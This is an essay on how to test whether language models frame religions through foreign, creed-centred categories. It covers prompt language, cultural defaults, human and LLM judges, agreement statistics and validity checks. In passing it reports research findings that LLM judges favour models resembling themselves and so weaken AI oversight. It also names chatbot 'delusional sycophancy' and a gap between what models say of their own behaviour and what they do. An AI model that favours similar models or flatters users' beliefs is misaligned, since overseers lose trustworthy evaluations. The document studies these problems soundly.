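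The two misfits also have to be equally bad, so the table says "Baptists" rather than "Christians". Ethiopian Orthodox Christians observe purity rules. For example, a new mother traditionally stays out of church for 40 days after the birth of a boy and 80 days after the birth of a girl. "Dharma" is an even less reliable choice because *dharm* is the everyday Hindi word for a religion, and *Isai dharm* means Christianity.

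As with the conversion test by Israelsen and colleagues, an asymmetry alone does not prove bias. Specialists would first have to agree on how badly each question fits.

### Ask in the tradition's own language

A tester could also ask "What is Shinto?" in English and "*Shintō to wa nan desu ka?*" in Japanese. If the creed-centred outline comes mainly from writing in English, a smaller share of the Japanese answer should be about doctrine.

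The language of a prompt can affect how models handle religion. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model linked fictional people in the United States into a network. Researchers changed only the language of the prompt. The largest effect was on how strongly the model grouped people by religion, and this grouping was considerably stronger with Hindi prompts than with English ones. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found cultural differences even in answers to general requests for advice.

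Weak command of a language could also produce a difference. A model that writes poor Yoruba may give a short, vague answer that contains little more than a definition. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models scored 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesian culture in Indonesian than in English. It also reports that models with little or no training in Persian could do better on questions about Iranian culture in English.

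Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, found a way to separate skill in a language from access to local knowledge. They gave about 80 models questions in English and in one of 13 other languages. Some questions concerned local culture and others did not. They then subtracted one gap from the other:

knowledge gap = (local language − English, on cultural questions) − (local language − English, on other questions)

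For Chinese, the average gap was +0.48 on cultural questions and −0.44 on the others, in units of estimated ability. The difference between these, 0.92 in favour of Chinese, is the knowledge gap. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language pairs, including many where the raw scores favoured English.

The same subtraction works for categories. Suppose the share of doctrine in answers about Shinto falls from 0.40 in English to 0.25 in Japanese, while for Evangelical Protestantism it falls from 0.50 to 0.45 (invented figures again). Writing in Japanese may account for 0.05 of the 0.15 drop for Shinto, which leaves 0.10 that is particular to Shinto. That remainder might still reflect the expected reader, because someone who writes in Japanese probably knows what a shrine is. Adding "I have just arrived from Brazil" to the Japanese question would help separate the effect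 of the expected reader from the effect of the language.

Comparing objections across languages is harder. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, most of the objections in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba were entirely indirect. The paper links this to cultures in which people communicate less directly, though the models' weaker performance in some of those languages might contribute. A judge that counted only direct contradictions would penalize models for objections that a Yoruba speaker might understand perfectly well.

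### Missing knowledge or an unhelpful default

GPT-4o said orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly said green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can know something about a culture and not use it by default. The researchers compared questions in English that stated the user's country with questions that hinted at it only through the language. Stating the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 points, and in one case by 68. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap.

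A similar test for religion needs only one added instruction: "Describe Shinto in the categories that participants themselves would use." The instruction must not mention shrines or practice, since that would supply the answer.

| Change after the instruction | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| An accurate account built around shrines, seasons and neighbours | The model had the concepts but did not use them by default |
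| New Japanese terms in the old outline | Unclear; the model may know only the vocabulary |
| Invented or misplaced rites | The model probably lacks the knowledge |
| No change | Unclear; the default may be strong or the concepts missing |

*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* gives an example of the last row. When GPT-4o mini did not count "Mother Earth" as religious, the researchers reworded the task, changed the examples and asked about "religious and spiritual language", but the label stayed the same. The paper concludes that the model appeared to equate religion with organised, doctrinal traditions. That may be right, but the failed rewording can't show whether the model lacked a wider concept or just did not apply it to that phrase.

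A changed answer can also mislead. The model might take "participants' categories" to mean "less doctrine", whichever tradition it is describing. The tester should give the same instruction for the Arya Samaj, whose members accept ten stated principles, and check that doctrine remains prominent in the answer. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that naming the country made stories more alike and more stereotyped, so an "insider" account of Shinto might consist mostly of stereotypes such as cherry blossom and serenity.

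Asking the model to answer as an insider is even riskier. When Khan and colleagues told models to respond like people from particular countries, the gap between the models' survey answers and the human answers was on average about six times the gap between people in different countries. An optimised prompt reduced this to about twice the gap between countries.

#### A semester of instructions at Heidelberg

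In *ChatGPT in the Study of Religion*, Prohl (2026) describes a course at Heidelberg University in the winter of 2025–26 in which students gave ChatGPT much more than one instruction. They gave it a "masterprompt", which set its role, style and structure of argument, and a separate framework from religious studies. The framework treated religion as a cultural practice, focused on how people label things as religious, and left aside whether religious claims are true. Students also chose and prepared the reading for each topic.

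In one study, similar instructions produced partly different texts, depending on the version of ChatGPT and the earlier conversation. The model could develop a line of thought it had been given, but it rarely made new conceptual connections without precise prompting. This is evidence that a framework does not determine the output, and it supports the advice to use new conversations and many repetitions.

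Prohl reports no baseline, so the course can't establish whether ChatGPT already had the concepts or got them from the prepared reading. The framework's categories also come from scholars, and participants might not recognise them. The published sample is about "tradwives", women who promote traditional domestic roles on social media, so it hardly tests how the model describes a religious tradition. A commentary printed with it calls the article readable but without scholarly value. It objects that the article describes an invented influencer and doesn't mention what such videos leave out, such as wives' financial dependence.

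Heidelberg University's *Project Profile RelAI* presents the project mainly as a way to teach students analytical distance. A future class could turn it into an experiment by leaving out the prepared reading and running the same questions with no instructions, with each set of instructions alone, and with both sets together.

#### Knowing that cultures vary

Developers can't give a model a special framework for every tradition. *Meta-Cultural Competence* proposes that the model instead identify where cultures are likely to differ, explain its assumptions, and ask the user for missing information. Asked the salvation question, such a model might say that many shrine-goers would not use the word "salvation" and ask whether the user is interested in a particular Shinto group.

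The paper measures only the first of these abilities, with an example about driving. Roughly two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model should be uncertain when a question names no country, and much less uncertain when it names Kenya. Entropy expresses that uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where each *p* is the probability of one answer. Two-thirds right and one-third left gives 0.92, and certainty about Kenya gives 0. In a trial with 25 questions and a small Llama model, naming Iran reduced the uncertainty for only 24% of the questions. Naming India or the United States did so for 48%.

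The researchers present this as an illustration, and it requires probabilities that many companies do not release. A more basic problem for religion is that the question includes the list of possible answers. A model could be suitably uncertain about what "people" believe happens after death, and suitably confident once the question names Jains or Baptists, without its answers reflecting that some people have no settled view but still visit the family grave.

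## Who can judge that a category is imposed, and do judges agree?

Every test of conceptual framing relies on somebody's judgement about whether a category fits a tradition. People write the codebook, choose the reference texts and decide how poorly a question about salvation fits Shinto. Practitioners, religious authorities, scholars and LLM judges could all make these judgements, but they would often disagree, even about an ordinary sentence such as "Hindus believe in one God in many forms".

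### Four readings of one sentence

Many practitioners would accept the sentence. In Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about God* (2021), 61% of Hindus in India said there is "only one God with many manifestations". Pew supplied that wording, though, so the figure can't show how many people would have raised the number of gods unprompted. Practitioners know best what they do at home and at the temple, but their practices vary a good deal. According to The Quint's *Shiva Most Popular Hindu Deity, Says Poll*, 46% of Hindus in western India feel close to Ganesha, compared with 15% in the Northeast, so a worshipper from Mumbai may be a poor judge of an account of Hindu practice in Assam. Practitioners may also favour whichever description makes their religion look respectable to outsiders.

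Clergy and other teachers know the texts and the official doctrine, but each has a school to defend, and their judgments would differ by school. A teacher of Advaita Vedanta could accept the sentence but add that the forms belong to a lower level of truth. Some devotees of Krishna would object that Krishna is the supreme God and the other gods are servants. The Arya Samaj would reject "in many forms" because it teaches that God has no form.

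Spokespeople also have a public image to defend. The Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that most Hindus are not polytheists, citing Pew's finding that only 7% of Hindus believe in multiple gods. In 2005 two other Hindu groups asked California to revise its sixth-grade history textbooks, and some of their edits presented Hinduism as the worship of one God. The state consulted a retired history professor, who supported most of the changes. Other academics then objected, as did some Dalit organisations, which represent the castes once called untouchable.

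Scholars of religion know where a phrase came from and how widely it applies. A historian might trace the sentence to the debates that reformers such as Rammohun Roy held with Christian missionaries. A Sanskritist could reply by citing a much older verse of the Rig Veda, in which the wise speak of what is one in many ways. An anthropologist might ask why the number of gods matters. Scholars have interests too, since a new criticism of an old category is often easier to publish than a finding that the category works fairly well.

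An LLM judge can evaluate thousands of answers and has no religious or professional stake in the result. But its information about Hinduism comes only from training, so if textbooks often introduce the religion with this sentence, the judge will probably accept it as accurate and polite.

The sentence is a fair summary of Pew's result, but it is much weaker as a definition of Hinduism because it makes the number of gods the main thing to know. How many gods there are matters more in Christianity and Islam than at most Hindu village festivals.

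#### Books as judges

A test can also use texts as the authority. For *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft 555 dilemmas for seven religious traditions and a secular one. Two LLM judges score a chatbot's advice from −1 to +1 against passages from each tradition's respected texts. When the prompt did not state the user's faith, chatbots tended to give secular, therapeutic advice. Adding one line saying that the user was a practising Sunni Muslim raised the average score by half a point.

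This standard suits a Catholic who asks about assisted dying, because the Catechism deals with it directly. It suits Taoism less well, because the benchmark builds its Taoist dilemmas around the *Tao Te Ching*, which many people who burn incense at a Taoist temple have never read. Experts audited only the Sunni, Jewish and Catholic material.

### Workshops in South Asia

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge pictures of their own cultures without telling them what a good picture was. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick one explains what the wink meant to the people present.

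The study involved 37 participants in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. They wrote prompts such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque, commented alone on the resulting images, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. Qadri and colleagues sorted the comments into five dimensions:

- **Incorrectness:** the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has the wrong shape.
- **Missingness:** pictures of Sri Lanka have no railway stations, post offices or beaches.
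- **Specificity:** a sari comes from the wrong region.
- **Coherence:** people go boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody would.
- **Connotation:** every Pakistani man has a beard, which repeats a Western stereotype.

A standard accuracy score would catch the tower but probably miss the rest. Some participants could not explain their objections and said only that a picture had the wrong "vibe".

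None of the five dimensions covers whether a category comes from somewhere else, but an example came up in the open discussion. A Kashmiri woman said that images that include Muslim women in hijabs for diversity show the majority where she lives, so what counts as diversity elsewhere "might actually be monotony in my area". She was objecting to the idea of diversity behind the images, which a form for rating diversity would not have let her do.

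The method is expensive because it needs local partners, recruitment, translation and hours of discussion. It also produces no single number for comparing models. Of the 37 participants, 30 were under 35. The participants judged images, and judging longer texts about religion would take even more time.

### Turning thick judgements into scores

In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) tried to keep some of this depth in an automatic test. They gave ten models social situations from four datasets and asked whether a behaviour was acceptable. In the thin version a model only picked an answer, while in the thick version it also explained its reasoning. GPT-5 then scored the explanations from 0 to 1, using a different measure for each dataset.

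| Measure | What the explanation had to do | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | State every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Give the subgroup's norm, not a general one | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Interpret a cultural symbol correctly | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

The low specificity scores suggest that models often know a country's general custom but not how a particular ethnic or religious group departs from it. Vo and Koyejo also conclude that the four measures capture independent skills, but this is harder to accept because each measure comes from its own dataset and the datasets may differ in difficulty. They say that thin tests overestimate competence, but when they weighted each answer category equally, the models scored higher on the thick version (0.74) than on the thin one (0.67).

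The larger problem for conceptual framing is that every explanation has to match a reference norm or description written in advance. A Pakistani participant in the workshops could reject the question, but GPT-5 can only compare an explanation with the reference. If the reference described a shrine visit as an expression of belief, a model that repeated this description would score well.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, doubt that cultural questions have a single reference answer. Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, is best known for the idea that readers understand a whole text through its parts and then reread the parts in light of the whole. Kommers and colleagues recommend that evaluations run over several exchanges, include people, and measure the cultural context as well as the output. A judge might read "Shinto has no founder", finish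 the answer, ask a follow-up question, and only then decide whether the remark corrected a common assumption or filled a slot in a template. The advice is sensible, but they don't test it, and a developer comparing two models would still need some kind of score.

### How much agreement is chance?

Suppose a practitioner and a scholar each read 100 statements about Hinduism and mark every category as imposed or fitting. The figures are invented.

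| | Scholar: imposed | Scholar: fits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practitioner: imposed** | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| **Practitioner: fits** | 12 | 73 | 85 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 81 statements, but, as with the coders earlier, some of that agreement is chance. If they had marked statements at random in these proportions, they would both say "imposed" 3% of the time (0.15 × 0.20) and both say "fits" 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80), and so agree on 71%. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

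kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.81 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.34

Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two judges, missing answers and ordered scales. A common rule is that an alpha of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports tentative ones.

Researchers sometimes report raw agreement for one comparison and chance-corrected agreement for another. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports 79% agreement between people and an LLM judge, and a kappa of 0.51 between its human annotators. Only kappa corrects for chance, so a reader cannot tell from these figures whether the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

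High agreement does not prove that a category fits. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people in 12 countries whether chatbots in short dialogues showed certain faults, including "delusional sycophancy", or reinforcing a user's fantastical beliefs. A Philippine dialogue tested for this fault with *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting can make a child ill. Raters in every country leaned towards leniency on this fault. But they could answer only "yes", "partially" or "no", so they could not object to treating *usog* as a possible delusion.

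### Is disagreement data or noise?

Convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans and a fresh, reliable meal to many Chinese people. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a test from 626 images that invite this sort of disagreement, and had five American and five Chinese raters score them. Ratings were consistent within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was −0.12, so one group's view of an image was almost no guide to the other's, and an average of all ten raters would not have represented either group.

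The same could happen with the sentence about Hindus. If five practitioners accept it and five historians reject it, 25 of the 45 pairs of judges disagree. A pooled statistic would make the judges look careless, although each group is unanimous. Discarding the disputed sentence would remove the kind of case a framing test is meant to examine.

Some benchmarks remove disputed cases. *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers, keeps an error only if every human validator accepts it. FaithfulBench compared the advice of seven Protestant traditions, found it identical on 78% of questions, and built its Protestant module from that consensus. It then dropped two more questions on which mainline and evangelical Protestants would differ. These rules make the remaining items easier to defend, but a model could score well on them while taking one side of every real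 dispute.

There are also good reasons to treat disagreement as noise. Raters get tired, and rules can be vague. Agreement among the political science coders more than doubled when they had clearer definitions. Some disagreements come from gaps in knowledge that discussion can fill. In the Pakistani workshop, people from the north described two ways of celebrating the festival of Nauroz, while a woman from Punjab had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. And if every dissent counts as a valid perspective, any group with a stake in the outcome can block a criticism by disagreeing with it.

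*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) recommends panels of three to five Islamic scholars from different schools of law and regions, who would measure how much they agree and then resolve their differences. This works for finding a misquoted verse but less well where the schools themselves differ, because the agreed answer may be the view of whoever argued best.

A tester can separate most of the noise from real disagreement by asking the same judges again a few weeks later, after a discussion. Verdicts that change are noise. If the judges repeat their verdicts and the split follows school, region or profession, the tester should publish a result for each group. A model's account of Hinduism might then be 0.10 from the practitioners' reference profile and 0.35 from the historians', which is more useful to a developer than an average of 0.22.

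### Do LLM judges share the fault?

An LLM judge may have learned about religion from much the same books and web pages as the model it is judging. If both associate religion with a founder, a scripture and a list of beliefs, the judge will not flag an answer organized around them. Nobody seems to have tested this for descriptions of religion, but research on other subjects makes it likely.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 other models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from their own families, though Llama and Mistral judges did not. FaithfulBench risks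 the same bias because one of its two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, is also among the five models it tests. Using a judge from another company helps only partly, since companies train on overlapping text. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of individualism in chatbots' advice, warns that both of its judges may share the bias it measures.

Model judges also miss the errors that require the most local knowledge. For *JuICE*, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh read 1,050 answers to everyday requests and marked the errors. One error was in a story that used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesian readers associate that scent with funerals. No model found more than 48% of the errors the people found. Across all the validated errors, the six best model judges found 38% to 69% of plain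 cultural inaccuracies but only 19% to 31% of cases where essential context was missing. The belief answer about Shinto is accurate but leaves out the visits, so model judges might well miss that omission too. Giving one model definitions and examples of each kind of error raised its detection of the subtler kinds by about 7 percentage points.

How well LLM judges agree with human readers also varies between communities. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compares how five LLM judges and 19 people from five African communities scored illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The correlation between their scores was strong for the Luo of Kenya (0.82 to 0.89) and fairly strong for the Hausa of Nigeria (0.67 to 0.80). For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no judge's correlation was statistically significant. For the Xichangana stories from Mozambique, the judges'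 scores were 35 to 45 points too high on a scale of 100. A tester who checked a judge only against Luo readers would have thought it reliable.

In *Jury Duty*, six models' scores for images of Chinese subjects were closer to those of Chinese raters than American raters, with average differences of 0.94 and 1.83 points on a five-point scale. On images of American subjects, the models were slightly closer to the Americans. Much of the lean towards Chinese raters came from the models' tendency to avoid low marks, which matched the more generous Chinese scores on the disputed images. Telling the models to answer as Americans reduced the lean but did not remove it. For a framing test, this tendency may matter more than any national lean, because a judge that avoids low marks would let most imposed categories pass.

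#### A scholarly voice

Instructing a judge to act as a professor of religious studies may change only its tone. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion at the University of Zurich, uses the label "pseudo-etic" for texts by AI-generated professors who comment on a small online movement that finds gods in language models. The texts sound like outside analysis and cite real scholars. Singler sent some of them anonymously to a few friends who are theologians at Cambridge. They responded extremely negatively, and one suspected AI. This is weak evidence, because the readers were few and had no human essays for comparison. The label is still useful, because an LLM judge's verdict that a category is "etic" could be pseudo-etic in the same way.

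#### Asking the judge for less

A tester can reduce the circularity by asking the judge only whether each statement reports an act or a teaching. This mostly requires careful reading, whereas deciding whether a category is imposed requires a theory of religion. People would then compare the counts with the reference profile.

Choosing the judge also takes expertise. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, a reviewer trained in Islamic studies compared five candidate judges on 20 questions. The benchmark uses one judge that is lenient about wording and one that is strict. Large disagreements go to a third judge, which had matched the reviewer most closely. This is more care than most benchmarks take, but the third judge's verdicts reflect one reviewer's outlook. AllFaith's judge had an easier task because it only had to detect any mention of religion.

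### Checks for a new test

A test can have reliable judges and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Researchers usually establish it through several checks, any of which could fail.

| Check | What the tester does | Sign of a faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Known texts | Scores texts that experts already agree are creed-centred, and accounts of festivals by ethnographers | The two sets get similar doctrine shares |
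| Justified doctrine | Scores a summary of Maimonides' thirteen principles against a suitable reference | The test calls the summary biased because it is about beliefs |
| Sentiment | Adds praise or insults without changing the outline | The framing score moves |
| Outline | Rearranges an answer around different categories and keeps its facts and tone | The framing score stays the same |
| Length and fluency | Shortens answers and simplifies their language | Short or plain answers look more biased |
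| Expert judgement | Compares scores with blind verdicts from practitioners and scholars, group by group | The scores match neither group |
| Readers' inferences | Asks readers what they would now expect of a shrine visitor | High-scoring answers mislead no more than low-scoring ones |

The sentiment check needs at least four texts: a warm and a hostile version of the belief answer, and the same for the shrine answer. The sentiment score should separate the warm versions from the hostile ones, and the framing score should separate the belief answers from the shrine answers. The two scores may correlate a little among real answers, because a writer who dislikes a tradition may also describe it carelessly. If they correlate almost perfectly, the new test is just measuring attitudinal bias under another name.

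The last check in the table is the most demanding and probably the most informative, because the problem with the belief answer was what readers would infer from it. Testers could give each version to a few hundred people who know little about Shinto, then ask them whether someone who doubts that Amaterasu exists would have any reason to visit a shrine.

People have to judge these comparisons. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers about their own behaviour with ratings of that behaviour by LLM judges and by people. The LLM judges' ratings tended to match the models' answers, but the human ratings of the same samples did not. A researcher using only LLM judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.
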